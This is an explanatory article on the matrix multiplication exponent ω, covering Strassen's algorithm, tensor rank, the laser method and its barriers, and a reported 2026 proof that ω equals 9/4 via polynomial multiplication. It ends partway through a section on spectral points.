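# The matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4: OpenAI's proof, how it works and what follows

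## What is the matrix multiplication exponent, and what was proved about it?

The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω (omega), measures how quickly the work of multiplying two square matrices grows as the matrices get larger. Doubling the number of rows and columns would multiply the work by about 8 if ω were 3, and by about 4 if ω were 2. The mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is less than 3, but nobody knew its exact value for the next 57 years.

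On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, a manuscript in which one of its unreleased models proves that the exponent, ω, is 9/4, or 2.25. Doubling the size of large matrices therefore multiplies the number of operations needed by about 4.76. Many researchers had hoped for a lower exponent. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) called "exponent two" the goal of the field.

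### From eight multiplications to seven

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply an n×n matrix A by an n×n matrix B, one takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the n products. The sum is one entry of the result C. For 2×2 matrices the schoolbook method looks like this, where A₁₂ is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A:

- C₁₁ = A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁
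- C₁₂ = A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂
- C₂₁ = A₂₁B₁₁ + A₂₂B₂₁
- C₂₂ = A₂₁B₁₂ + A₂₂B₂₂

The four lines contain eight products, or 2³, and the same method takes n³ multiplications for n×n matrices (Pietraho, 2022, *Fast matrix multiplication*). This is because each of the n² entries of C takes n multiplications. For n = 1000, the total is a billion.

Strassen found that seven products are enough if one multiplies sums of entries instead of single entries:

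- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

The entries of C are then sums and differences of these seven numbers:

- C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇
- C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅
- C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄
- C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆

Multiplying out the brackets confirms each line. For example, C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅ = A₁₁B₁₂ − A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, and the two middle terms cancel.

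Strassen's scheme is hardly worthwhile for a single pair of 2×2 matrices, since it saves one multiplication but raises the number of additions and subtractions from 4 to 18. It becomes useful for larger matrices because the letters in its formulas can also stand for blocks. If we cut each n×n matrix into four n/2 × n/2 quarters and let A₁₁, A₁₂ and so on stand for those quarters, the formulas still hold. Unlike with numbers, swapping two matrices can change their product, but the scheme always keeps a combination of A's blocks on the left and a combination of B's on the right.

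Each of the seven block products is now itself a matrix multiplication of half the size, and the same trick applies to it. Two 4×4 matrices take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications of numbers in place of 64, and two 8×8 matrices take 343 in place of 512. In general, if n = 2ᵏ, one can halve the matrices k times and ends up with 7ᵏ multiplications. Since 7 = 2^(log₂7), this is the same as n^(log₂7), or about n^2.807. (If n is not a power of 2, one pads the matrices with zeros.)

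The extra additions do not change the exponent, because adding two matrices takes only one step per entry. If T(n) is the total number of operations, then T(n) = 7·T(n/2) + 18·(n/2)², which has the solution T(n) = 7·n^(log₂7) − 6n². So the additions increase the number of operations by a factor of at most 7, however large n is.

How much an exponent can matter is easiest to see at one size:

| Exponent | n to that power, for n = 1000 | What it corresponds to |
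|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000,000,000 | the schoolbook method |
| 2.807 | about 260,000,000 | Strassen's method of 1969 |
| 2.371 | about 13,000,000 | the best upper bound before September 2026 |
| 2.25 | about 5,600,000 | the exponent proved in November 2026 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | the number of entries in the product |

These figures leave out the constant in front of the power of n, so they are not running times or exact operation counts. The constant matters even for Strassen's method. At n = 1024, Strassen's method takes 282 million multiplications, about a quarter of the schoolbook method's 1.07 billion. With additions included, the totals are 1.97 billion and 2.15 billion operations, a saving of only 8 percent. The algorithms behind the lower exponents have far larger constants.

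### The exact definition

To define ω exactly, one must specify the field that the matrix entries come from. A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The complex numbers form a field, and so do the integers modulo 2, which consist of only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The ordinary integers do not, because 1 divided by 2 is not an integer. The choice of field could matter, since an algorithm that divides by 2 fails modulo 2, where 2 equals 0. Strassen's scheme only adds, subtracts and multiplies, so it works over every field, but some later methods were first developed only for the complex numbers.

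The other ingredient is the arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of additions, subtractions, multiplications and perhaps divisions that turns inputs into outputs. The same list has to work for every pair of matrices of a given size, so a circuit can't skip steps when a matrix is full of zeros. A circuit's size is its number of steps, each counted once no matter how many digits the numbers have.

The exponent ω is the smallest number such that circuits can multiply two n×n matrices with about n^ω operations. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a constant K such that K·n^(ω+ε) operations are enough for every n. The definition includes ε because no single algorithm need reach ω itself. A sequence of algorithms with exponents 2.26, 2.251, 2.2501 and so on proves ω ≤ 2.25 just as well as one algorithm with exponent 2.25. An algorithm that uses n^2.25 times the logarithm of n operations also counts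 as having exponent 2.25, since a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

ω is at least 2 because the product has n² entries, all different expressions in the inputs, and a circuit needs at least one step to produce each. Proving a higher lower bound was extremely hard. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the strongest earlier results showed only that one needs at least a constant multiple of n² multiplications, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n². A constant multiple doesn't change the exponent, so before November 2026 nobody could rule out ω = 2.

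### Matrix multiplication as a tensor

Researchers usually study ω through tensors rather than directly through circuits. Tensors turn the search for an algorithm into a question about three-dimensional arrays of numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gives the standard definitions, a few of which are needed below.

Matrix multiplication is a bilinear problem, which means that every output is a sum of products of one entry of A and one entry of B. Such a problem can be written as an array with three directions, or legs, called its tensor. The positions along the first leg correspond to the entries of A, those along the second to the entries of B, and those along the third to the outputs. A cell contains 1 if the product of its A-entry and its B-entry appears in its output, and 0 otherwise. (In other bilinear problems a product may have a coefficient,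 such as 3 or −1, which then goes in the cell.)

The matrix multiplication tensor for 2×2 matrices has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, eight of which hold a 1. The cell for A₁₂, B₂₁ and C₁₁ holds a 1 because A₁₂B₂₁ is part of C₁₁. The cell for A₁₂, B₂₁ and C₂₂ holds a 0 because that product is not part of C₂₂. The tensor ⟨a,b,c⟩ describes the product of an a×b matrix and a b×c matrix, and it contains a·b·c ones, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method.

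With a single multiplication, an algorithm can multiply a weighted sum of the entries of A by a weighted sum of the entries of B and add the product to the outputs, again with weights. In the tensor of this operation, the number in each cell is the weight of its A-entry times the weight of its B-entry times the weight of its output. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of tensors of this form that add up to it, which is also the smallest number of scalar multiplications needed to solve the problem.

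In these terms, Strassen's scheme proves that ⟨2,2,2⟩ has rank at most 7. His product M₁ combines two entries of A with two entries of B and is used in two outputs, C₁₁ and C₂₂, so its simple tensor has eight nonzero cells. Only two are needed, A₁₁B₁₁ in C₁₁ and A₂₂B₂₂ in C₂₂. The other six cancel against cells of the remaining products.

Another definition of rank treats tensors as problems and compares their difficulty. The unit tensor ⟨r⟩ represents r separate multiplications of two numbers. A tensor T is a restriction of a tensor S if one can solve T by taking weighted sums of its inputs, feeding them into S, and taking weighted sums of the outputs. The rank of T is the smallest r for which T is a restriction of ⟨r⟩.

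Degeneration is a looser kind of reduction, which allows an error that vanishes as a formal parameter ε goes to zero. A small example makes the difference plain. Suppose one wants the two numbers a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, which are the first two coefficients of the product of the polynomials a₀ + a₁t and b₀ + b₁t. An exact computation takes three multiplications. But take only the two products

- P = a₀b₀
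- Q = (a₀ + εa₁)(b₀ + εb₁)

P is the first number, and (Q − P)/ε equals a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + εa₁b₁, which is the second number plus an error, εa₁b₁, that shrinks with ε. The border rank is the smallest number of multiplications that suffice for this kind of approximation. This tensor has rank 3 and border rank 2. The formal definition treats ε as a symbol and sorts terms by powers of it. It requires no notion of "small", so degeneration makes sense even over the integers modulo 2.

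Tensors can also be combined, most often in two ways. The direct sum of S and T is the problem of solving both, with no shared inputs or outputs. The tensor product of S and T nests one problem in the other, as in a block matrix, whose entries are themselves matrices. For matrix multiplication the sizes multiply, so the tensor product of ⟨a,b,c⟩ and ⟨d,e,f⟩ is ⟨ad,be,cf⟩. If S takes r multiplications and T takes s, the nested problem takes at most r·s.

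### Why one small case bounds ω

These rules turn a scheme for one fixed size into a bound for all sizes. Suppose r multiplications suffice for m×m matrices. The tensor product of k copies of ⟨m,m,m⟩ is the tensor for mᵏ × mᵏ matrices, and its rank is at most rᵏ. If n = mᵏ, then rᵏ = n^(log r / log m) multiplications suffice for n×n matrices, so ω ≤ log r / log m. Amanov and colleagues trace this rule to Strassen's 1969 paper. With m = 2 and r = 7, the rule gives 2.807 again. A scheme for 3×3 matrices would need 21 or fewer multiplications to improve on this, since 22 would give about 2.814.

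Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that people find it hard to think of the best algorithm for a 100-by-100 matrix, but that a fast algorithm for small matrices also yields one for large matrices. However, even the 3-by-3 case was not fully solved at the time.

Border rank works as well as rank in this rule, even though the algorithms it counts have an error, because the error can be removed. To remove it, one treats ε as a symbol and keeps only the coefficient that holds the answer. This increases the number of multiplications by a factor that grows roughly with the square of the highest power of ε one has to track. When one nests the scheme k times, that power grows only in proportion to k, so the factor grows like k², while the main count grows like rᵏ. For large k, the factor therefore no longer affects the exponent.

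Direct sums also give bounds on ω. Arnold Schönhage proved in 1981 that if r multiplications suffice, even in the approximate sense, to compute several unrelated products of square matrices of sizes n₁, n₂, …, then n₁^ω + n₂^ω + … ≤ r. For a single product, this is the earlier rule. The general form helps because a way to compute many separate products with few multiplications is as useful as a way to compute one, and it is often easier to find.

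### The theorem of November 24, 2026

The main theorem of OpenAI's manuscript is that ω = 9/4 over every field. The manuscript is 111 pages long, and Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that its only named author is "OpenAI".

The equation ω = 9/4 combines an upper bound and a lower bound. The upper bound, ω ≤ 9/4, means that for any exponent above 2.25, such as 2.2501, there are circuits that multiply matrices with that exponent. OpenAI had already proved this over the complex numbers in a manuscript of October 2, 2026, and Amanov and colleagues extended it to every field later that month. The lower bound, ω ≥ 9/4, is new, and it means that no possible circuit can achieve an exponent below 2.25, such as 2.2499. The new manuscript also gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions needed for each fixed size n.

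So multiplying matrices takes more work than writing down the answer. The answer has n² entries, and the work grows like n² times n^(1/4). That last factor is about 5.6 for n = 1000 and 10 for n = 10,000. It grows slowly but without limit, unlike a constant factor such as Bläser's 2.5.

The main dates are these:

- **1969:** Strassen multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven products and proves ω ≤ 2.807.
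- **By 2024:** Decades of slow improvement have brought the upper bound down to about 2.371, according to Maier.
- **Late September 2026:** A manuscript in OpenAI's collection lowers it to less than 2.258 over the complex numbers, again by Maier's account.
- **October 2, 2026:** OpenAI's next manuscript proves ω ≤ 9/4 over the complex numbers.
- **October 2026:** Further proofs of the upper bound follow, among them the constructive one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) and, on October 22, the proof by Amanov and colleagues for every field.
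- **November 24, 2026:** OpenAI publishes the matching lower bound, and with it ω = 9/4 over every field.

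## How far had people and machines brought the exponent down before October 2026?

Between 1969 and 1990 the upper bound on ω fell from 2.807 to 2.3755. Over the next 36 years the methods of that period lowered it by only another 0.0043, about a hundredth as much. Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the main records. These are the ones up to 2014:

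| Year | Who | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Volker Strassen | 2.8074 |
| 1978 | Victor Pan | 2.796 |
| 1979 | Dario Bini, Milvio Capovani, Francesco Romani and Grazia Lotti | 2.7799 |
| 1981 | Arnold Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1982 | Francesco Romani | 2.517 |
| 1982 | Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd | 2.4956 |
| 1986 | Volker Strassen | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd | 2.375477 |
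| 2010 | Andrew Stothers | 2.37369 |
| 2012 | Virginia Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 |
| 2014 | François Le Gall | 2.3728639 |

### Approximate products and products computed together

In 1979, Bini and his co-authors found an approximate scheme, of the kind measured by border rank, that multiplies a 3×2 matrix by a 2×2 matrix with 10 multiplications instead of the schoolbook 12. By symmetry, the shapes ⟨2,3,2⟩ and ⟨2,2,3⟩ can also be done with 10. Nesting the three schemes multiplies 12×12 matrices with 10³ = 1,000 multiplications instead of 1,728, which lowers the bound on the exponent to log 1000 / log 12, or about 2.7799.

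Schönhage then found that two unrelated products can be cheaper together than apart. Suppose one wants all 16 products xᵢyⱼ of four numbers x₁, …, x₄ with four numbers y₁, …, y₄. From separate inputs, one also wants the inner product of two lists of nine numbers (multiply them pair by pair and add up the results). Done separately, the two tasks take 16 + 9 = 25 multiplications. Schönhage needed 17:

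1. Write the two lists as 3×3 squares u and v, and enlarge both to 4×4. The square u gets a fourth row that makes each column sum to zero, and a fourth column of zeros. The square v gets a fourth column that makes each row sum to zero, and a fourth row of zeros.
2. Compute the 16 products (xᵢ + εuᵢⱼ)(yⱼ + εvᵢⱼ). Each equals xᵢyⱼ plus an error that vanishes with ε, which settles the first task.
3. Add up all 16. The terms with a single ε cancel because of the zero sums, which leaves (x₁ + … + x₄)(y₁ + … + y₄) plus ε² times the inner product. The added entries of u always meet a zero in v, and vice versa, so they contribute nothing.
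4. Compute (x₁ + … + x₄)(y₁ + … + y₄) with a 17th multiplication, subtract it and divide by ε².

Schönhage's sum inequality turns this saving into a bound on ω. For rectangular products, the term n^ω in the inequality becomes (abc)^(ω/3), where a, b and c are the dimensions. The example therefore gives 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17, which implies ω < 2.55 (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014, *Fast Matrix Multiplication: Limitations of the Laser Method*). Schönhage lowered the bound to 2.522 with a more elaborate construction.

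### The laser method

The sum inequality applies only to products that share no inputs or outputs. In 1986 Strassen found a way to extract such products from a tensor whose parts overlap, and called it the laser method. Coppersmith and Winograd soon found a tensor that worked very well with it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2020), in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*, noted that all the fast algorithms since then had combined the laser method with tensors of this family.

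The Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, which has a size parameter q, is the sum of six small matrix products: ⟨1,1,q⟩, ⟨1,q,1⟩, ⟨q,1,1⟩ and three single multiplications. Together these products contain 3q + 3 multiplications of numbers, but the tensor's border rank is only q + 2. For q = 6, that means 8 multiplications instead of 21. However, the six products share variables. If they were independent, the sum inequality would give ω < 1, which is impossible.

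The laser method removes the overlaps as follows:

1. Divide the q + 2 variables on each leg of the tensor into three groups, labelled 0, 1 and 2, with 1, q and 1 variables. Each of the six pieces uses one group from each leg, and its three labels always add up to 2.
2. Take the tensor product of N copies, for a large N. This costs about (q + 2)^N multiplications and contains 6^N pieces, each of which is again a matrix product. Each group of variables now has a string of N digits as its label.
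3. Set the variables in many of the groups to zero. First keep only the groups whose strings contain 0, 1 and 2 in chosen proportions. Then remove more groups until no two surviving pieces share one.
4. Apply the sum inequality to the surviving pieces, which are now independent.

Removing overlaps could easily destroy most of the pieces. Coppersmith and Winograd avoided this with a hashing scheme built on sets of whole numbers in which no three are equally spaced. The scheme keeps almost as many independent products as there are strings with the right proportions, and that number of strings is the upper limit for any scheme.

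The resulting bound is short enough to write down. Let α be the share of the N positions that come from the three larger pieces. The digits 0, 1 and 2 then occur in the proportions (2 − α)/3, 2α/3 and (1 − α)/3. The number of such strings is about 2^(HN), where H is the entropy of the three proportions (the sum of −p·log₂p over them). Each surviving product contains q^(αN) multiplications, so the sum inequality becomes

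H + (ω/3)·α·log₂q ≤ log₂(q + 2).

A larger α makes the surviving products bigger but leaves fewer of them. For q = 6, the best compromise is α ≈ 0.95, which gives ω < 2.3872.

### Higher powers and diminishing returns

Coppersmith and Winograd lowered the bound on the exponent from 2.3872 to 2.3755 by starting from the square of their tensor. Ambainis and colleagues were the first to explain why this helps, even though the method takes a huge power of the tensor anyway. Adding up the labels of the square's 36 pieces regroups them into 15, and some pieces merge into larger matrix products. For example, two overlapping pieces of shape ⟨1,1,q⟩ become one piece of shape ⟨1,1,2q⟩, whereas without merging the method could keep only one of the two.

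Three of the 15 new pieces are not matrix products, so Coppersmith and Winograd applied the laser method again to those. Higher powers need more of these nested steps. The third power brought no improvement, and nobody worked out the fourth until Stothers automated the calculation in 2010. Vassilevska Williams then reached the eighth power and Le Gall the thirty-second. Going from the eighth to the thirty-second lowered the bound only from 2.3728642 to 2.3728639.

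Further progress came from wasting less at each step. The refined laser method of 2020 reduced a loss that occurs when the chosen proportions of digits do not determine which pieces survive, and it lowered the bound to 2.3728596. Duan, Wu and Zhou (2022) made a larger improvement in *Faster Matrix Multiplication via Asymmetric Hashing* by identifying what they called combination loss. Earlier analyses selected large pieces that shared no group of variables, then broke those pieces into matrix products, setting more variables to zero along the way. But two large pieces can safely share a group if each ends up using a different part of it, so the earlier analyses discarded some pieces that they could have kept.

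Keeping both pieces is hard because the steps that trim one may delete variables that the other needs. Duan and his co-authors allowed sharing on one leg of the tensor and forbade it on the other two, which gave them enough information to divide up the shared groups. This lowered the bound obtained from the tensor's square to 2.374631 and, with the eighth power, the record to 2.371866. Vassilevska Williams, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided the shared groups more finely in *New Bounds for Matrix Multiplication* and reached 2.371552. Alman, Duan and colleagues (2024) allowed sharing on two legs in *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* and reached 2.371339. They found it surprising that treating the legs unequally helps, since the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor is symmetric in its three legs.

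### Machine optimisation in 2026

By this stage, finding a bound meant solving a large numerical optimization problem. The method of Alman and colleagues has thousands of adjustable parameters, mostly probabilities that fix the proportions at each level of the recursion. Any values that satisfy the constraints give a valid upper bound on ω, even if they are not optimal, so a better search can lower the bound without new theory.

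In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues carried out such a search in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and the group includes Josh Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou. They went from the fourth power of the tensor to the eighth, which raised the number of parameters from about 25,000 to nearly 7 million.

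The older program stepped through an irregular tree of subproblems, which made it hard to run in parallel. The new one pads the tree with dummy nodes and groups similar nodes so a graphics processor can handle many at once. The team also replaced the standard solver with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. They rewrote the probabilities so that every setting of the parameters is valid. They also used the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm to compute certain maximum-entropy distributions that the older program had treated as extra unknowns.

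These changes lowered the bound by about 0.000097. The team then gave the program to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite code and builds on the versions that score best. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor and started from the best solution its predecessor had found. AlphaEvolve's changes account for about 40 percent of the total improvement of 0.000162. The team then rounded the solution to exact fractions and checked every constraint without floating-point arithmetic. The result was ω < 2.371177.

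That number comes from Dupont and colleagues, although some accounts credit it to OpenAI. OpenAI only compares it with its own bound, 9/4, in its October 2 manuscript. Alman and colleagues also give the number in their revised abstract and credit it to Dupont and colleagues.

The record within this framework fell twice more. On October 5, a developer who goes by BSD released a computer-checkable certificate for 2.371169353. The next day Zadeh published 2.37115924. He cut the search to 212,820 coordinates by making many parts of the recursion share their parameters. He also rescaled the parameters of rare pieces, which the search tends to neglect because they have little effect on the bound, and added a correction with six controls because the smallest of three quantities limits the result at several stages. His certificate consists of exact fractions, and anyone can check it with a short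 program that needs only Python's standard library.

OpenAI's manuscript was dated four days earlier and gave a far lower bound than Zadeh's. For n = 1,000,000, Zadeh's improvement on 2.371177 makes n^ω about 0.025 percent smaller, while going from his exponent to 9/4 makes it 5.3 times smaller.

### Why the laser method could not reach 2

Researchers had known since 2014 that this line of work could lower the bound on ω only so far. A barrier theorem shows that a given method cannot prove a bound below some number. The exponent itself could still be lower, and a different method might prove that.

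Ambainis and colleagues proved two such limits. The analysis that Coppersmith, Winograd and their successors had used until then could not get below 2.3725 at any power. A wider class of variants, which allows any merging of pieces, could not get below 2.3078 for q = 5, the value used for the later records. The combination-loss analysis got below the first limit because it gets more out of the smaller pieces, but Duan and colleagues acknowledged that the second still applied to it. Since 2.3078 is greater than 9/4, no optimisation in the style of 2026 could have reached the true exponent with that tensor.

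These limits left open whether a better way of using the same tensors might reach 2, perhaps by letting q grow. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2018) ruled out much of that possibility in *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication*, proving that a broad class of methods cannot bring the exponent below a constant greater than 2 that is the same for every q. They did not calculate the constant.

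Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam (2018), in *Barriers for fast matrix multiplication from irreversibility*, found a simple reason for such limits. Suppose we use r separate multiplications to build a large power of some tensor T, then convert that power back into separate multiplications. If the conversion loses some, we get back only about r^(1/i), where i is greater than 1 and is called the irreversibility of T.

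Suppose T yields an algorithm with exponent τ, so that r = n^τ multiplications are enough for n×n matrices. Strassen had shown that an n×n matrix product can itself be used to perform about n² separate multiplications. Going through T recovers at most r^(1/i) = n^(τ/i) of the original r multiplications, so n² is at most about n^(τ/i), and τ is at least 2i. A tensor with i > 1, which loses multiplications on this round trip, therefore cannot be used to prove ω = 2.

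For the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, this argument gives a limit of 2.16 for q = 1, rising to 2.21 for q = 5. *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, 2018) independently obtained a limit of 2.16805 for every q, even with arbitrary degenerations. Alman also proved that if the laser method fails to give 2 for a suitable tensor, no degeneration of that tensor's powers can give 2. In hindsight, Coppersmith and Winograd's result of 2.376 was evidence that their tensor could not reach 2.

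The argument still allowed some tensors to give ω = 2. A smaller relative of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, without the three single multiplications and with q = 2, had a limit of exactly 2. Coppersmith and Winograd had observed that ω = 2 would follow if the N-th power of this tensor needed only about 3^N multiplications. The argument applies to one fixed tensor at a time, so a sequence of less and less irreversible tensors could still reach 2. Christandl and colleagues gave one such sequence, the tensors for multiplying polynomials and dropping the highest powers. Their limit starts at 2.17 and approaches 2 as the polynomials get longer. The algorithm that reached 9/4 also starts from polynomial multiplication.

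## How does multiplying polynomials give an algorithm with exponent 9/4?

Multiplying polynomials takes few arithmetic operations, and a long polynomial product contains many small matrix products. OpenAI's proof of ω ≤ 9/4 compares how much matrix multiplication one can extract from a polynomial product with how many operations the polynomial product takes.

The proof is in *An Upper Bound of 9/4 for the Matrix Multiplication Exponent*, which OpenAI dated October 2, 2026. It had two forerunners, both dated September 24 in the bibliography of *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026). *Complex Matrix Multiplication Below 2.258 and Rectangular Bounds* lowered the upper bound from about 2.3712 to 2.258, a drop about 26 times as large as that of the previous 36 years. *Staggered extraction for exact matrix multiplication over every field* was not limited to the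 complex numbers.

The October proof shows that algorithms with exponents as close to 9/4 as one likes must exist, but it does not construct any, as Xie (2026) points out in *What the Machine Invented*. Mathematicians soon reworked the proof. Amanov and colleagues gave a version for every field. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* both gave explicit algorithms. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) found a derivation that takes about a page once the ingredients are in place.

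### What a polynomial product costs

The polynomial multiplication tensor P(a,b) describes the product of a polynomial with a coefficients and one with b coefficients. If a = 1, the first polynomial is just a number x. Multiplying it by y₀ + y₁t + y₂t² gives the coefficients xy₀, xy₁ and xy₂, which are also the entries of the product of the 1×1 matrix (x) and the 1×3 matrix (y₀ y₁ y₂). So P(1,3) is the same tensor as ⟨1,1,3⟩, and in general P(1,b) is the same as ⟨1,1,b⟩.

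This links polynomials to matrix products of every shape. The tensor ⟨a,b,c⟩ is the tensor product of ⟨a,1,1⟩, ⟨1,b,1⟩ and ⟨1,1,c⟩. The first multiplies a list of a numbers by a single number, and the second is the inner product of two lists of b numbers. They are the polynomial products P(1,a) and P(1,b), respectively, with their legs reordered, meaning that inputs and outputs have exchanged roles.

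Longer polynomials are where the savings begin. The schoolbook method multiplies x₀ + x₁t by y₀ + y₁t with four multiplications, but three are enough:

- x₀y₀ is the first coefficient of the product.
- x₁y₁ is the last coefficient.
- (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁), minus the other two products, is the middle coefficient x₀y₁ + x₁y₀.

The general principle is interpolation. The product of the two polynomials has a + b − 1 coefficients, and its values at a + b − 1 points determine them all. Each value takes one multiplication, because we can evaluate the two polynomials separately and multiply the results. Two polynomials with 100 coefficients each therefore need 199 multiplications instead of 10,000.

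A small field, such as the integers modulo 2, may not have enough points. Amanov and colleagues therefore use expressions in a formal symbol as extra points, which shows that P(a,b) has border rank at most a + b − 1 over every field.

### Three products out of one

We can multiply a polynomial f by two others, g₁ and g₂, with a single long product. We write the coefficients of g₁ and g₂ one after the other in one polynomial, with a gap of zeros between them so that the two results do not overlap. If f has a coefficients, the gap needs a − 1 zeros.

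The tripling degeneration uses that gap for a third product. The smallest interesting case has f = f₀ + f₁t and multiplies it by a polynomial with four coefficients:

x + εz₁t + εz₀t² + yt³.

The coefficients of the result are

- f₀x
- f₁x + εf₀z₁
- ε(f₀z₀ + f₁z₁)
- f₀y + εf₁z₀
- f₁y

As ε goes to zero, the first two become f·x and the last two become f·y. The middle one, divided by ε, is the inner product f₀z₀ + f₁z₁. So P(2,4), which takes 5 multiplications, contains two multiples of f and one inner product. Computing these three separately would take 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 multiplications.

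In general, P(a, 3b+a−1) degenerates to three smaller problems with the same f. Two are ordinary products P(a,b). The third is P(a,b) with its second and third legs exchanged, so its second input is a list of a + b − 1 numbers and its output has b numbers. Here f slides along the list and forms an inner product at each position. For a = b = 2, the third problem takes h₀, h₁, h₂ and returns f₀h₀ + f₁h₁ and f₀h₁ + f₁h₂.

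### Trading equal lengths for unequal ones

Tripling needs a long second polynomial, but interpolation saves the most when both polynomials are long. The concavity degeneration connects the two situations by turning two products of f with polynomials of b coefficients into one product of f with a polynomial of b + 1 coefficients and another with a polynomial of b − 1 coefficients.

For b = 2, the task is to compute f·u, where u = u₀ + u₁t + u₂t², and f·p, where p is a single number. One may only multiply f by polynomials with two coefficients. Choose

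- G = εu₀ + (εu₁ − p)t
- H = p + εu₂t

and compute fG and fH. The terms with p cancel in G + tH, which leaves εu. Therefore (fG + t·fH)/ε is exactly f·u. The other product, fH, is f·p plus an error that vanishes with ε.

Over the complex numbers, Amanov and colleagues also derive this trade from the Clebsch–Gordan rule, which physicists use to combine the spins of two particles. That rule can fail over other fields, such as the integers modulo 2, but the calculation above works over every field.

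Amanov and colleagues combine the two degenerations in an example that starts with four copies of P(2,2), all with the same f. Only the lengths of the second polynomials change:

1. Start with lengths 2, 2, 2, 2.
2. Trade within each pair to get 1, 3, 3, 1.
3. Trade the two 3s for 2 and 4. The lengths are now 1, 2, 4, 1.
4. Apply tripling to the product of length 4, which yields two multiples of f and an inner product.

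One copy of P(2,2) is left over and can go into the next round. The other three copies become four multiples of f and one inner product, which contain 4·2 + 2 = 10 multiplications. Each copy of P(2,2) therefore yields 10/3 multiplications on average, all inside matrix products, and takes 3 multiplications to compute.

### Separating products that share a factor

The products obtained so far all have f in common, so Schönhage's sum inequality does not apply to them.

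The separation lemma, which is central to OpenAI's proof, keeps about half of the products in the group. Running the whole group several times with a different f each time, and using only one product from each run, would keep only one in m, where m is the number of products in the group.

Take a group of two problems that share the input x. Write them x·u and x∗v, since they may be different kinds of product. The aim is to get x₁·u₁ and x₁·u₂ from the first problem, and x₂∗v₁ and x₂∗v₂ from the second, so that the two no longer have an input in common. Three runs of the group are enough:

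| Run | Shared input | Input for the first problem | Input for the second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | u₁ | v₁ |
| 2 | x₁ + εx₂ | u₁ + u₂ | v₁ + ε²v₂ |
| 3 | εx₂ | u₂ | ε²v₂ |

In the first problem, run 1 gives x₁·u₁. Subtracting runs 1 and 3 from run 2 leaves x₁·u₂ + εx₂·u₁, which is the second desired product plus a vanishing error. In the second problem, the same subtraction leaves εx₂∗v₁ + ε²x₁∗v₂. Dividing by ε gives x₂∗v₁ plus a vanishing error. Dividing run 3 by ε³ gives x₂∗v₂.

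This is the three-multiplication scheme for P(2,2) with each multiplication replaced by a run of the whole group. The powers of ε suppress x₂ in the first problem and x₁ in the second. A group of m problems uses P(m,m), which takes 2m − 1 runs. This gives m independent problems, each with its own shared input and m different second inputs. The runs compute m(2m − 1) products in total, of which m² remain.

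According to Xie, OpenAI's original proof separated the products with a discrete Fourier transform. That transform needs roots of unity that exist in the complex numbers but not in many other fields. Doğan and colleagues credit H. Lü with the first separation that works over fields of any characteristic, including the integers modulo 2.

### Spectral points and Strassen's duality

There are infinitely many ways to combine these steps, and Amanov and colleagues call the search for the best one daunting. OpenAI's proof avoids this search by using a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s.

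A spectral point is a function φ that assigns a number φ(T) ≥ 0 to every tensor T and obeys four rules:

- A single multiplication has the value 1.
- The value of a direct sum is the sum of the values.
- The value of a tensor product is the product of the values.
- If T is a restriction of S, then φ(T) ≤ φ(S).

One can think of a spectral point as a consistent price list for computational problems. Solving two unrelated problems costs the sum of their prices, and a problem that reduces to another never costs more than the other one. The set of all spectral points is the asymptotic spectrum. (OpenAI's manuscript calls them tensor characters.)

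The simplest spectral points come from ordinary matrix rank. To compute one, we write the tensor as a table with one row for each entry of A and one column for each pair of an entry of B and an entry of the output, then count the linearly independent rows. For 2×2 matrix multiplication, this gives 4.

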